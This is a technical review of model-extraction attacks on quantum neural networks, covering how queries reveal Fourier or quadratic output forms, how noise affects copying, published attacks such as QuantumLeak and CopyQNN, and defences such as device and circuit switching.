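Dziedzic and colleagues had more success with encoders. As a watermark, they trained the victim so that its vectors revealed whether a photo had been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees, which ordinary encoders should not reveal. Copies retained this property, and for a CIFAR-10 encoder the p-value was about 10⁻¹³ after 10,000 queries. The owner has to train the encoder with the watermark from the start, and the test could mistake an independently developed encoder for a copy if it happens to preserve the same information about rotation.

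## What a quantum neural network computes and how much queries reveal

A quantum neural network (QNN) is a circuit of operations on a quantum computer, some of them adjustable, that its owner trains much like an ordinary neural network. An attacker who knows how the circuit takes in its data can often write down a formula, with a fixed number of unknowns, that covers every answer the circuit could give. The attacker then solves for the unknowns much as they would for logistic regression. The difficulty of the theft depends mainly on the number of unknowns, even though two other facts suggest that a QNN should be hard to copy: its answers are noisy averages, and a large QNN may be impossible to simulate on a conventional computer.

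### Qubits, gates and measurement

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state consists of two numbers, α and β, called amplitudes, which can be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the original state. The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so three qubits have eight.

A gate changes the amplitudes linearly, so each new amplitude is a weighted sum of the old ones. For example, a rotation by an angle t turns a qubit in state 0 into one with amplitudes cos(t/2) and sin(t/2). Gates that act on two qubits can entangle them, so that separate descriptions of the qubits can't capture their joint state.

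A QNN works in three steps:

1. Encode the input in the state of the qubits.
2. Apply adjustable gates. Training sets their angles, which play the role of weights.
3. Measure one or more qubits.

One run of the circuit, called a shot, yields only a few bits. The computer therefore repeats the run, perhaps 1,000 times, and averages the results. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the average for a qubit approaches its expectation value, which lies between −1 and 1.

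There are two common ways to encode an input. In angle encoding, each feature (one number in the input) sets the rotation angle of its own qubit, so eight features need eight qubits. In amplitude encoding, the features are divided by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1, and the results become the amplitudes. Eight features then fit into three qubits, and the 784 pixels of a small digit image fit into ten. Another paper titled *SoK*, on attacks against quantum machine learning, found that amplitude encoding was more accurate in noiseless simulations, while shallow circuits with angle encoding were more robust to noise.

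### Why the no-cloning theorem does not prevent theft

Few companies own a quantum computer, so a QNN is likely to be a cloud service. *QuantumLeak* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a service in which the customer sends data and the provider runs the circuit and returns probabilities. *From membership privacy leakage to Quantum Machine Unlearning* (Su, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which an ordinary computer also combines the circuit's expectation values into logits and applies softmax.

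No device can duplicate an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Quantum operations are linear, so a device that turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11 would turn a qubit with amplitudes α and β into a pair with amplitude α for 00 and β for 11. Two true copies would also have an amplitude of αβ for each of 01 and 10. Su and colleagues point out that an intruder therefore can't save a copy of the state halfway through the circuit, and that measuring it there would disturb the computation.

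An attacker who only sends queries wants to copy the function that maps inputs to outputs, and doesn't need the quantum state to do so. The provider prepares a new state for every shot and returns ordinary numbers, which anyone can store. The no-cloning theorem does not protect a function that customers can query repeatedly.

### Angle encoding gives a sum of sines and cosines

Suppose that a circuit encodes a single feature x in one rotation. The numbers in this gate are cos(x/2) and ±sin(x/2). Since all the other gates are linear, every amplitude at the end has the form

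u · cos(x/2) + v · sin(x/2)

where u and v don't depend on x. Probabilities are squares of amplitudes, so they contain only cos²(x/2), sin²(x/2) and the product cos(x/2) · sin(x/2). These equal (1 + cos x)/2, (1 − cos x)/2 and (sin x)/2, so any expectation value is

f(x) = a + b · cos x + c · sin x

Three queries are enough to find the three unknowns:

| x | Answer | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | a + b = 0.70 |
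| π/2 | −0.20 | a + c = −0.20 |
| π | −0.50 | a − b = −0.50 |

The solution is a = 0.10, b = 0.60 and c = −0.30, and the copy predicts 0.17 for x = 1. Adding qubits or adjustable gates to the circuit would change the three numbers but not how many there are. The attacker doesn't learn the gate angles, because many circuits produce the same function.

Schuld, Sweke and Meyer (2020) showed in *The effect of data encoding on the expressive power* that the output is always a finite Fourier series, a sum of sines and cosines with fixed frequencies. The encoding gates determine the frequencies, and the whole circuit determines how strongly each one contributes. If the owner encodes x in L rotations instead of one, the series also contains cos 2x, sin 2x and so on up to cos Lx and sin Lx, so it has 2L + 1 unknown coefficients.

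An owner can get more frequencies from the same number of gates by scaling the angles. Three rotations by x give seven unknowns, but rotations by x, 3x and 9x give 27. The lecture notes *Quantum machine learning* (2025) discuss an exponential encoding that may allow a quantum speed-up if the adjustable part of the circuit is flexible enough.

The number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of features. A feature that enters once contributes 1, cos x or sin x to each term, so two features allow nine terms and eight allow 3⁸ = 6,561. If each of d features enters L times, there are up to (2L + 1)^d terms. To find them all, the attacker picks 2L + 1 evenly spaced values for each feature, queries every combination, and applies a discrete Fourier transform to the results. For eight features that enter once, this takes 6,561 queries, or about 6.6 million runs of the circuit at 1,000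 shots per query.

Some circuits use far fewer terms than this maximum. The result of measuring a qubit depends only on the qubits that gates have connected to it, which may be few in a shallow circuit. If only three of the eight features can influence the result, 27 terms remain. According to *Supervised Learning with Quantum Hamiltonian Embeddings* (2026), the number of frequencies in a shallow circuit with local measurements grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and so does the number of queries needed to copy the circuit.

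The attacker has to know or guess how the circuit encodes the data. Guessing too high a value of L requires more queries but does no other harm, because the extra terms come out close to zero. A bigger obstacle is a provider that applies a hidden transformation to the inputs before encoding them, because the attacker then can't choose the angles directly.

### Amplitude encoding gives a quadratic form

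In amplitude encoding, the starting amplitudes are the features x₁, …, x_N divided by √(x₁² + … + x_N²). Gates are linear, so every amplitude at the end is a weighted sum of the features divided by the same root. Squaring these sums gives products of pairs of features. For real inputs, an expectation value is therefore

f(x) = (sum over all i and j of Q_ij · x_i · x_j) / (x₁² + … + x_N²)

where Q is a table of fixed numbers with Q_ij = Q_ji. The top line is called a quadratic form.

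Combining two published formulas gives the same quadratic form. Jerbi, Gyurik and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows of quantum machine learning*, write a QNN's output as a linear function of the encoded state's density matrix, a table that describes the state. *Limitations of Amplitude Encoding on Quantum Classification* (2025) gives this table for amplitude encoding, and for real inputs its entries are x_i · x_j divided by the sum of the squared inputs.

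Q is symmetric, so it has at most N(N + 1)/2 different entries, or 36 for eight features and 136 for sixteen, however deep the circuit is. The attacker can read them off almost directly. An input with a 1 for feature i and zeros elsewhere returns Q_ii, and an input with a 1 for both i and j returns (Q_ii + Q_jj)/2 + Q_ij. Eight features take 8 queries of the first kind and 28 of the second. If the service returns several expectation values, each has its own Q, but the same queries reveal them all.

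The two encodings differ enormously in how many unknowns they allow:

| Features | Angle encoding, entering once | Angle encoding, entering twice | Amplitude encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 625 | 10 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 390,625 | 36 |
| 16 | 43 million | 153 billion | 136 |
| 784 | about 10³⁷⁴ | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | 307,720 |

Amplitude encoding needs so few unknowns because it uses so few qubits. Its unknowns also grow exponentially with the number of qubits, and twenty qubits filled with data would have about 550 billion.

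A final softmax does not protect the model, because the class probabilities still reveal the differences between logits. If each logit is a weighted sum of expectation values plus a constant, each difference is again a Fourier series or a quadratic form divided by the sum of squares. The differences would no longer have these forms if another neural network with hidden layers followed the measurement. Hard labels also make the attack more difficult. Each point where the label changes gives one equation, but shot noise makes the label flip at random near that point.

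### Shot noise and hardware noise

The equations above assume exact answers. A real answer is an average over a limited number of shots, with a typical error of

√((1 − f²) / number of shots)

With 1,000 shots, this error is at most about 0.03, and halving it takes four times as many shots. If an attacker measures every point of the Fourier grid once and solves for all the terms, the errors carry over to the copy, which deviates from the exact function by about as much as a single answer from the victim does. Unlike the victim, the copy always makes the same error on the same input.

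Guaranteeing a small error on every possible input costs much more. Schreiber, Eisert and Meyer (2022) give a sufficient number of shots in *Classical surrogates for quantum learning models*. For expectation values between −1 and 1 and a grid of T points, the total is

(2T / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + T · log 2)

where ε is the largest permitted error and δ the probability of exceeding it. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the one-feature model with three unknowns takes about 3,000 shots. The model with 6,561 unknowns takes about 6 billion, because the total grows roughly with the square of T.

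Quantum hardware also introduces errors. Qubits lose their state through contact with their surroundings, gates rotate qubits by slightly wrong angles, and measurements sometimes give the wrong result. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) gives typical qubit error rates of one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. On the IBM machine that Fu and colleagues used, the error rate for a two-qubit gate was 2.44%.

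Such noise can leave the form of the answer unchanged. A standard model, depolarizing noise, randomly flips a qubit's state in one of three ways with a total probability p. Applied just before the measurement, this noise multiplies the expectation value by 1 − 4p/3. With p = 0.03, the function from the example becomes 0.096 + 0.576 · cos x − 0.288 · sin x. It still has three unknowns, which three queries reveal. The attacker copies the noisy function rather than the ideal one, but customers also receive the noisy one.

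There are exceptions even when the noise is constant. An encoding gate that always rotates by 1.01x instead of x shifts the frequencies. In amplitude encoding, the gates that prepare the state depend on the input, so errors in them can distort the quadratic form.

Drifting noise causes a different problem, because the attacker's equations no longer describe the same function. Suppose the answer at x = 0 is the undistorted 0.70, but by the time the attacker queries x = π, noise has changed the answer there from −0.50 to −0.45. The attacker then calculates a = 0.125 and b = 0.575, which match neither the earlier function nor the later one. The attacker could at least detect the drift by repeating a reference query from time to time. *CopyQNN* (2025), which describes an attack that trains a copy instead of solving equations, reports that noise varying between rounds of queries considerably reduced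 the accuracy of copies made with an earlier method.

### Copies made by the owner

Most research on these copies is about deployment rather than theft. Schreiber and colleagues proposed that an owner train a QNN on quantum hardware and then replace it with a "classical surrogate", a model that runs on an ordinary computer and gives nearly the same answers. They build the surrogate as an attacker would, by querying the QNN on a grid of inputs and fitting a Fourier series to its outputs.

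In *Shadow models of a quantum model for cloud cover*, Keller, Schwabe and Eyring (2026) did this with a trained QNN that predicts how much of a cell in a climate model is covered by clouds. The QNN has six features, each encoded twice, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 terms. Copying it takes only 15,625 queries, while a single 20-year climate simulation could call the QNN about 10 trillion times. Interpolating between grid points without knowledge of the encoding took about 60 billion points to come within 5% of the QNN's error on test data.

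In a simulation without noise, about 7,500 of the 15,625 terms were enough to come within the same 5%. For a larger version of the circuit, about 12,500 of 531,441 terms were enough. The researchers had to measure all the terms to tell which to keep, so dropping the others made the copy smaller but did not save queries. Dropping the other terms also removed some of the shot noise, since each term adds its own error. In simulations with noise, the reduced copies often predicted cloud cover better than the QNN they came from.

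Keller and colleagues then built copies from the answers of a real quantum computer, the 53-qubit Euro-Q-Exa in Germany, with 1,000 shots per query and no error correction. On average, the copies again had a lower error than the QNN running on the same machine. The results varied from day to day with the machine's calibration, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the copying. Still, the hardware noise was fairly stable. The mean squared difference between the machine's predictions in different runs was about a tenth of the difference between its predictions and those of a simulation with shot noise. This stability helps an attacker, who needs the noise to stay the same while collecting answers.

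#### Copying without the full grid

The grid becomes impractical at around eight features if the circuit encodes them several times. Keller and colleagues considered a version that encodes eight features five times. It has 214 million terms, too many for their method.

Hernicht, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2025) avoided the grid in *Enhancing the Scalability of Classical Surrogates for Real-World Quantum Machine Learning Applications*. They queried a QNN with its own training data and fitted only a random sample of the possible frequencies. Between four and eight qubits, the number of queries and frequencies they needed grew linearly instead of exponentially. They also copied a nine-qubit model that forecasts energy demand at a power plant. On test data scaled to run from 0 to 1, the copy's mean squared error was 0.0224, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. A thief with similar data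 could make a rough copy the same way, but it might be wrong on unusual inputs. Random sampling also doesn't work for every model, and Keller and colleagues found that on theirs it could not compete with their other methods.

An attacker may also care about only part of the input space. Nair and Ferrie (2025), in *Local surrogates for quantum machine learning*, fitted small quantum models to limited regions and then converted them into classical models. The fits were good in small regions but worsened as the regions grew. The tests were simulations with one or two features, and the models could not fit four of the 13 two-feature functions well.

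### When the number of queries must be huge

Jerbi and colleagues constructed a QNN that nobody can copy efficiently through queries alone. It uses angle encoding and contains a secret string of n bits. If every input angle is 0 or π, the model returns 1 when the pattern of angles matches the secret and 0 otherwise. The attacker has to try patterns one by one, and with 30 features there are about a billion. In the model's Fourier series, 2ⁿ terms have the same size, so none can be left out. But the owner can read the secret with one measurement inside the circuit and immediately write a classical copy.

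This result depends on requiring the copy to be right on every input. A useless copy that always returns 0 would match the QNN on all but one of those billion combinations. *Learnable yet not simulable* (Wang, Du and Tao, 2026) therefore studies the average error over random inputs. It measures how widely a function spreads over its 3^d possible terms and proves that the number of examples needed to learn the function grows exponentially with this spread. If the spread grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of qubits, a polynomial number of examples is enough. The review *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar condition, that most of the weight must lie on a polynomial number of frequencies.

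Wang and colleagues also proved, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that some circuits are easy to learn from their answers even though no ordinary computer can efficiently simulate them from a full description. A circuit that is hard to simulate is therefore not necessarily safe from copying. But their efficient learning method runs the circuit forwards and backwards as part of a larger quantum computation, which the owner can do but a customer who receives only numbers can't.

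### What this means for theft and for quantum advantage

If an ordinary computer can run a copy, any advantage of the quantum model must come from its training. Schreiber and colleagues tested for this advantage by fitting the Fourier series directly to the training data, without a QNN. On three datasets, including one of Californian house prices, the classical model always fitted the training data better, and they found no advantage for the QNNs on new data either. They point out that QNNs with better circuit designs might improve on this. Knitter, Mei and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Neural Fourier Surrogates for Data Reuploading Quantum Neural Networks*, where an ordinary neural network restricted to a QNN's frequencies performed about as well as QNNs on standard tabular datasets.

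A QNN with few unknowns is therefore easy to copy but may not be worth copying. A competitor with the same training data could build an equally good classical model without querying the QNN. As with ordinary networks, theft is more attractive if the training data is private.

Copying would be most valuable where quantum training works better than classical training. Jerbi and colleagues proved that such cases exist, assuming that a problem related to RSA encryption is hard for ordinary computers. In their example, a quantum computer finds a secret key during training, and an ordinary computer can then use the key to classify any input. A classical learner that sees only labelled examples can do little better than guess. A thief who queries the finished model with random inputs gets only such examples, so a thief with an ordinary computer can't copy the model this way. Jerbi and colleagues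 also showed, under another common assumption, that some quantum models have no efficient classical copy, so even their owners could not make one. A likely example is a model that computes discrete logarithms, another problem used in cryptography.

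## Training copies of quantum neural networks from noisy answers

An attacker who doesn't know how a quantum neural network encodes its inputs can't set up equations for its output, but can still train a copy on its answers. Researchers published four attacks of this kind in 2024 and 2025. The attacks use the same loop of querying and training as attacks on ordinary networks, but the answers come from a machine that makes errors, and three of the four focus mainly on handling those errors.

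### Copying small models in simulation

Kundu, Kundu and Ghosh (2024) attacked hybrid models in *Evaluating Efficacy of Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses on Quantum Neural Networks*. In these models, a four-qubit circuit passes its expectation values to an ordinary linear layer, which computes class probabilities. Each victim model sorted images into four classes, such as the digits 0 to 3. An ordinary neural network first compressed each image from 784 pixels to eight numbers, and the circuit encoded two of these in each qubit as rotation angles. Each answer was an average over 1,000 shots.

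The attacker in these tests knows only what inputs the service accepts and what its answers look like. To copy the digit model, the researchers sent it 700 inputs made from pictures of clothing, Japanese characters and letters, so no query showed a digit. The digit model had been trained on 700 examples.

Kundu and colleagues simulated the quantum computers because the queues for real ones are long. They added five kinds of error, including flipped qubits and wrong readings, with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. They trained the copy on a simulated machine whose noise differed from the victim's, since a real attacker may not know which hardware the provider uses.

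Training a circuit on quantum hardware is awkward. For an ordinary network, a program can trace backwards how each weight affected the loss, but a quantum computer can't do this, because reading the qubits halfway through would disturb them. The researchers therefore used a method that shifts all the gate angles θ at once by a small amount c, in random directions, and compares the losses:

slope for angle i ≈ [loss(θ + cΔ) − loss(θ − cΔ)] / (2c · Δ_i)

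Each Δ_i is randomly +1 or −1. Two measurements of the loss are enough for one training step, however many angles the circuit has, but the estimated slopes are rough.

These are the accuracies on test images, in per cent:

| Victim's task | Victim | Copy, soft labels | Copy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 89.6 | 88.0 | 72.6 |
| Clothing and accessories | 85.6 | 82.3 | 77.6 |
| Japanese characters | 79.6 | 77.6 | 68.0 |

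With soft labels, the copies were 1.6 to 3.3 points less accurate than the victims, or five to ten of the 300 test images. With so few images, each accuracy has a margin of error of almost four points, so the copies may have been just as accurate. Hard labels lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 15 points. This fits the results for ordinary image classifiers, where hiding the probabilities mainly hurts attackers who query with unrelated images. Kundu and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity, so their results don't show how often the copies repeated the victims' mistakes.

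More queries made training the copy faster but hardly changed its final accuracy. Copies with eight qubits did best and copies with two did worst, which suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the size of the victim's circuit should use a large circuit for the copy. Randomly generated inputs worked much worse than images from other datasets, whichever kind of label the victim returned.

A copy whose qubits never interact outperformed the most complex circuit Kundu and colleagues tried, which had the most gates and the most entanglement. They suggest that a simple circuit accumulates fewer errors. It also computes a much simpler function, because each qubit's result depends only on the two features encoded in it. If each feature enters once, a logit has at most 33 unknowns, compared with up to 6,561 when all four qubits are entangled. An ordinary computer can easily run such a model. If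 the copy is good enough, entanglement can't have contributed much to the victim's answers on these tasks.

### Voting among several copies

In QuantumLeak, Fu and colleagues attacked four-qubit models on a real quantum computer, a 27-qubit IBM machine. Each victim had to tell two classes apart, such as the digits 0 and 1 or T-shirts and trousers, from images reduced to eight numbers. The attack has four steps:

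1. Send 6,000 images of the right kind to the victim in three rounds, eight hours apart, which makes 18,000 queries. The noise differs between rounds, so the errors differ too.
2. Draw a separate random sample of the stored answers for each of several copies. A sample can contain the same answer twice and leave others out.
3. Train each copy on its own sample, using a loss that limits the influence of badly wrong answers.
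4. Let the copies vote on every new input.

The loss in step 3 is the Huber loss. If a is the difference between the copy's answer and the stored one, it is

L(a) = a² / 2 if |a| ≤ δ

L(a) = δ · (|a| − δ/2) if |a| > δ

where the attacker chooses δ. Under the first formula, the push on the copy grows in proportion to the difference. Under the second it stays at δ. Suppose that δ is 0.1 and that noise has shifted one stored answer by 0.5. If the copy's own answer is correct, the plain squared loss pushes it towards the wrong answer with a strength of 0.5, and the Huber loss with a strength of only 0.1.

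Voting helps if the copies make different mistakes. If five copies were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. In practice their mistakes overlap, because all the copies learn from the same machine's errors. Fu and colleagues found that going from three copies to five raised accuracy by up to 7.67 points, while going from five to seven added at most 1.59.

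They compared their attack with CloudLeak, the 2020 attack that fine-tunes a pretrained copy with the help of adversarial examples. The accuracies are again in per cent:

| Task | Victim, simulated without noise | Victim on the IBM machine | CloudLeak | QuantumLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 89.55 | 86.18 | 79.40 | 86.75 |
| Digits 2 and 3 | 84.22 | 81.44 | 76.50 | 81.49 |
| T-shirts and trousers | 77.02 | 75.47 | 70.10 | 75.67 |
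| Pullovers and dresses | 76.92 | 76.05 | 69.20 | 75.84 |

QuantumLeak beat CloudLeak by 4.99 to 7.35 points and roughly matched the accuracy customers would get from the victims. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the small test set of 500 images may have influenced the results. With so few images, each accuracy has a margin of error of three to four points, so a copy that appears equal to its victim could be slightly better or worse. The advantage over CloudLeak is more convincing because it appears in all four tasks.

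Some of the other results are erratic. Copies with only one layer of adjustable gates rose in accuracy from 54.8% with 1,500 queries to 74.6% with 3,000, then fell to 68.6% with 6,000. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the copies memorised noise. Large differences between training runs may be a better explanation, because more data usually reduces overfitting and this was the smallest circuit they tried.

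The attack also worked best when the copies used the victim's own circuit design. Copies that used one of two other published designs were clearly less accurate. Fu and colleagues argue that QNN developers use only a few standard designs, so an attacker who tries them all will probably include the right one. That is plausible for now, but this assumption gives the attacker in the main results more information than a customer who sees only answers would have.

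Such an attacker might be able to solve for the output function directly, without training anything. The paper describes the victim's encoding as amplitude encoding in one place and angle encoding in another, but with either one, eight features that each enter once give at most 6,561 unknowns. That is well below 18,000, so the direct approach might have taken fewer queries if the noise was stable enough.

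### Deciding which answers to trust

QuantumLeak did much worse when its developers tested it again. In *Quantum Neural Network Extraction Attack via Split Co-Teaching*, Fu and Chen (2024) ran it on a 127-qubit IBM machine with 3,000 images, half as many as before, and five rounds of queries instead of three. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 to 9.9 points, and its lead over CloudLeak shrank to less than 2.5 points. The total number of queries fell by only a sixth, to 15,000.

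Fu and Chen blame noise that changes during the day. On one day in June 2024, the error rate of a one-qubit gate varied by 31% and that of a two-qubit gate by 10%. In absolute terms, the two-qubit error rate only moved between 0.46% and 0.50%. A circuit with 16 two-qubit gates would run without a two-qubit error 92.9% of the time at the lower rate and 92.2% at the higher one. If the answers really changed a lot between rounds, most of the change must have had other causes, such as measurement errors or interference between neighbouring qubits.

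Their remedy builds on co-teaching, a method for training ordinary networks on unreliable labels. Ordinary networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so early in training a high loss suggests a wrong label. Co-teaching trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss and passes them to the other to train on. This exchange helps because a network trained only on its own picks could keep reinforcing its own mistakes.

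When Fu and Chen looked at the losses of QNNs after one pass through the data, they found that clean and noisy examples were spread almost evenly across the same range. A high loss therefore revealed little about whether an answer was wrong. They added a test that doesn't depend on the loss, which compares the victim's answers to the same input in different rounds. In this invented example, two inputs get the following probabilities for the digit 1:

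| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Input B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

If variation is measured by the largest gap and the threshold is 0.15, which worked best in one of Fu and Chen's tests, input A counts as robust and input B as vulnerable to noise. The attack then trains two copies by co-teaching on both groups, but discards a larger share of high-loss examples from the vulnerable group. In the test with the digits 0 and 1, 72.6% of the inputs counted as robust and the copy reached 92.6% accuracy. The victim that Fu and Chen had trained reached 98.8% in a simulation without noise.

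Across five tasks, split co-teaching beat CloudLeak by 6.5 to 9.5 points and QuantumLeak by 0.1 to 3.7. On a test set of 1,000 images, 0.1 points is a single image. These results imply that QuantumLeak was at least 2.8 points ahead of CloudLeak on every task (6.5 minus 3.7), which conflicts with the earlier finding that it was less than 2.5 points ahead. The earlier comparison may have used different settings.

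The explanation for the gain is also incomplete. Within each group, the attack still chooses examples by their loss, although Fu and Chen had found this to be a poor way to choose them for QNNs. In their preliminary tests, ordinary co-teaching, without the split, beat QuantumLeak by 1.8 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing QuantumLeak's voting copies, which made the results worse when combined with co-teaching.

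#### The opposite rule

*CopyQNN*, a 2025 attack by a team that includes Fu and Chen, also filters the victim's answers by their variance, but it treats low variance as the sign of noise. An attacker using this rule would distrust input A in the example and keep input B.

Which rule is better depends on the kind of noise, which an attacker who sees only the answers may not know. If the noise changes from round to round, unstable answers are the suspicious ones. But strong, constant noise can push all answers towards 50:50, and they then agree with one another because little of the original signal is left.

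The rest of the attack reduces the number of answers needed. The attacker first pretrains the copy by contrastive learning, which requires no queries, then transfers it to the victim's task and trains it on the victim's answers. *CopyQNN* uses 200 answers, compared with QuantumLeak's 18,000.

The average accuracies over ten two-class tasks make it possible to check what the filter contributes:

| Attack | Average accuracy |
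|---|---|
| CopyQNN with the recommended filter | 79.0% |
| CopyQNN without a filter | 79.5% |
| Naive baseline | 74.1% |
| QuantumLeak | 70.3% |

The attack did slightly better without the filter, so the filter can't explain the improvement. The improvement more likely came from pretraining and transfer, as in attacks on ordinary networks.

The 8.7-point lead over QuantumLeak is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it probably comes from four of the ten tasks, on which QuantumLeak scored between 50% and 52%, no better than guessing. QuantumLeak must have averaged about 83% on the other six, and *CopyQNN* lost to it on three tasks, both with the filter and without. Since *CopyQNN* needed only 200 answers, QuantumLeak's failures with 18,000 may reflect a problem with its training rather than useless answers. The 90-fold reduction in queries is the more important result.

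### What these attacks would be worth to a thief

The victim models in the first three papers have four qubits, whose state consists of 16 amplitudes, so a laptop can simulate them exactly. QuantumLeak's victims were also more accurate in simulation than on IBM's machine. An owner would therefore have no reason to run these models on quantum hardware.

Their tasks are also easy for ordinary models. *SoK*, the survey of attacks on quantum machine learning, compared quantum and classical networks on all ten digits instead of two or four. A small classical network reached 96.6% accuracy, and the best quantum network reached 92.6% in a simulation without noise. With a 1% error probability added to the gates, that quantum network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, and no other quantum network exceeded 59.2%.

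The same holds for data that a company might want to classify. In *Matched but Not Better*, Siraj, Habib and Ruban (2026) gave quantum and classical models the same four inputs from each of six medical datasets. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it. None of the four-qubit models was significantly better than any of the classical ones. A classifier with trained gates, the type most similar to the victim models above, scored 0.007 lower on average than the best classical model.

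Siraj and colleagues also tested a second type of quantum model, which classifies patients by comparing their encoded quantum states. Removing its entanglement did not affect its performance. *Better than classical?*, a broader benchmark from 2024, similarly reports that models without entanglement did as well as or better than most other quantum models, though two designs did worse without it. Kundu and colleagues' result with the simplest copy is therefore not unusual.

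A thief would also save little. At $0.04 per label, the price used earlier for everyday photos, people could label QuantumLeak's 6,000 images for $240, and their labels would contain no quantum noise. Fu and Chen quote a price of $1.60 per second for IBM's quantum computers. If a query took a tenth of a second and the provider passed on the cost, 18,000 queries would come to $2,880. *CopyQNN* would be much cheaper, but people could label 200 images for $8. The digit and clothing images come from public datasets that already include the correct labels.

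The attacker might not need a quantum copy either. Kundu and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Fu and Chen all trained QNNs as copies, and QNNs are slow to train and have noise of their own. None of these three papers tests a small classical network trained on the same answers. A thief who wants a working product would naturally choose one, and the classical surrogates that owners build from their own QNNs suggest that it could work.

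#### Few targets and no replications

The attacks assume that companies sell answers from trained QNNs, but there is little sign of such a market. When Fu and Chen introduce "QNN-as-a-service", they cite the websites of PennyLane (a programming library), Google's quantum research group, and a platform called Quantum AI. Recent commercial and public offerings give customers access to hardware instead. *Oracle set to bring quantum computing to OCI for hybrid AI workloads* (Swain, 2026) describes a planned cloud service that will let customers use Helios, Quantinuum's quantum computer. The European LUMI AI Factory (2026) offers computing infrastructure and expert help. Customers of such services bring their own models, so the provider has no model for them to copy.

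A QNN too large to simulate might be worth stealing if it did something that classical models can't. The published experiments provide little evidence about that case. Copying such a QNN might take far more queries, and training the copy would require a large quantum computer unless a classical copy was good enough.

Three of the four attacks come from one group at Indiana University, and no outside team seems to have repeated any of them. Replication matters because most of QuantumLeak's advantage over CloudLeak disappeared under new conditions in Fu and Chen's second test. *SoK* lists model extraction among the threats to quantum models but tests five other attacks. In a survey from May 2026, Razavi-Far and colleagues describe query-based attacks on quantum models as less explored and often tested only in simulation.

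In *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, Brügmann, Herr and colleagues (2026) attacked a QNN through its hardware, a trapped-ion quantum computer, which uses charged atoms as qubits. They gathered information about the circuit through side channels, designed adversarial examples, and produced the necessary disturbance through crosstalk, the unwanted effect that operations on some qubits have on others. They aimed to make the model give wrong answers, not to build a copy to use or sell.

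## Defences for quantum neural networks

Both customers and cloud providers can steal a quantum neural network. A customer sends inputs and sees only the answers, as in the attacks of the previous section. A provider, or someone who works there, sees the circuit, because most owners rent their quantum computer and have to send it their gates. *Entangled Threats* (Debus, Wendlinger et al., 2025) also lists the co-tenant, who shares the machine and may pick up traces of other users' circuits. A defence against customers usually does nothing against a provider, and vice versa.

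### Switching between devices and circuits

Kundu and colleagues, who copied four-qubit models in simulation, tested two defences against customers who try to copy a model. Both rely on differences in quantum computers' errors, gates and qubit connections. In device switching, the owner runs each query on one of two devices, chosen at random with equal probability. The owner trains the model mostly on one device and then briefly on the other, so that it works on both. In circuit switching, the owner trains two different circuits, one for each device, and picks one at random for each query. Customers don't know how many circuits there are.

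The researchers compared the resulting answers with those of one circuit on one device. For hard labels, they counted how often the class changed. For soft labels, they measured how much probability moved from one class to another. The figures are in per cent:

| Victim's task | Hard labels, device switching | Hard labels, circuit switching | Soft labels, device switching | Soft labels, circuit switching |
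|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.3 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Clothing and accessories | 8.1 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Japanese characters | 8.4 | 14.3 | 4.7 | 6.4 |

Some of these changes would happen without a defence, since two averages over 1,000 shots differ slightly even on the same device.

Most copies lost little or no accuracy. The clearest exception was the copy of the clothing model under circuit switching, which became about 13% less accurate. The soft labels also changed most in that case. The researchers trained all these copies on soft labels, so the results don't show how much the larger changes to hard labels would reduce a copy's accuracy.

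The copies still work well because a model trained on a random mixture of answers learns the average, as it does with random noise. Suppose one device gives an image a 0.80 probability of being a 1, and the other gives 0.60. About half the training steps on such images push the copy towards 0.80 and half towards 0.60, so its output settles near 0.70 and the predicted digit stays the same.

Switching doesn't stop an attacker who solves equations either. If one device returns 0.10 + 0.60 · cos x − 0.30 · sin x and a noisier one returns 0.096 + 0.576 · cos x − 0.288 · sin x, their average is 0.098 + 0.588 · cos x − 0.294 · sin x, which still has only three coefficients for the attacker to find. Two different circuits also average to a function of this form if they encode the input in the same way.

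When the two circuits disagree, their average follows the more confident one. A thief may therefore end up with a better model than the customers, who get one of the two circuits at random. The average is least useful when both circuits are confident but disagree, which may have happened more often with the clothing model.

Honest customers get a less reliable service, because the same image can get a different label from one day to the next. Returning only hard labels would often work better, since in the same study it lowered the copies' accuracy by 5 to 15 points without altering customers' answers.

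#### Do models trained on noisy hardware resist disturbance?

Kundu and colleagues concluded more broadly from these results that models trained on noisy quantum hardware naturally resist any defence or attack based on small disturbances. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of noise, because they trained every copy with noise and had no noise-free copy for comparison. Averaging would also explain the result without any quantum effect, since ordinary networks tolerate random changes to their training answers too.

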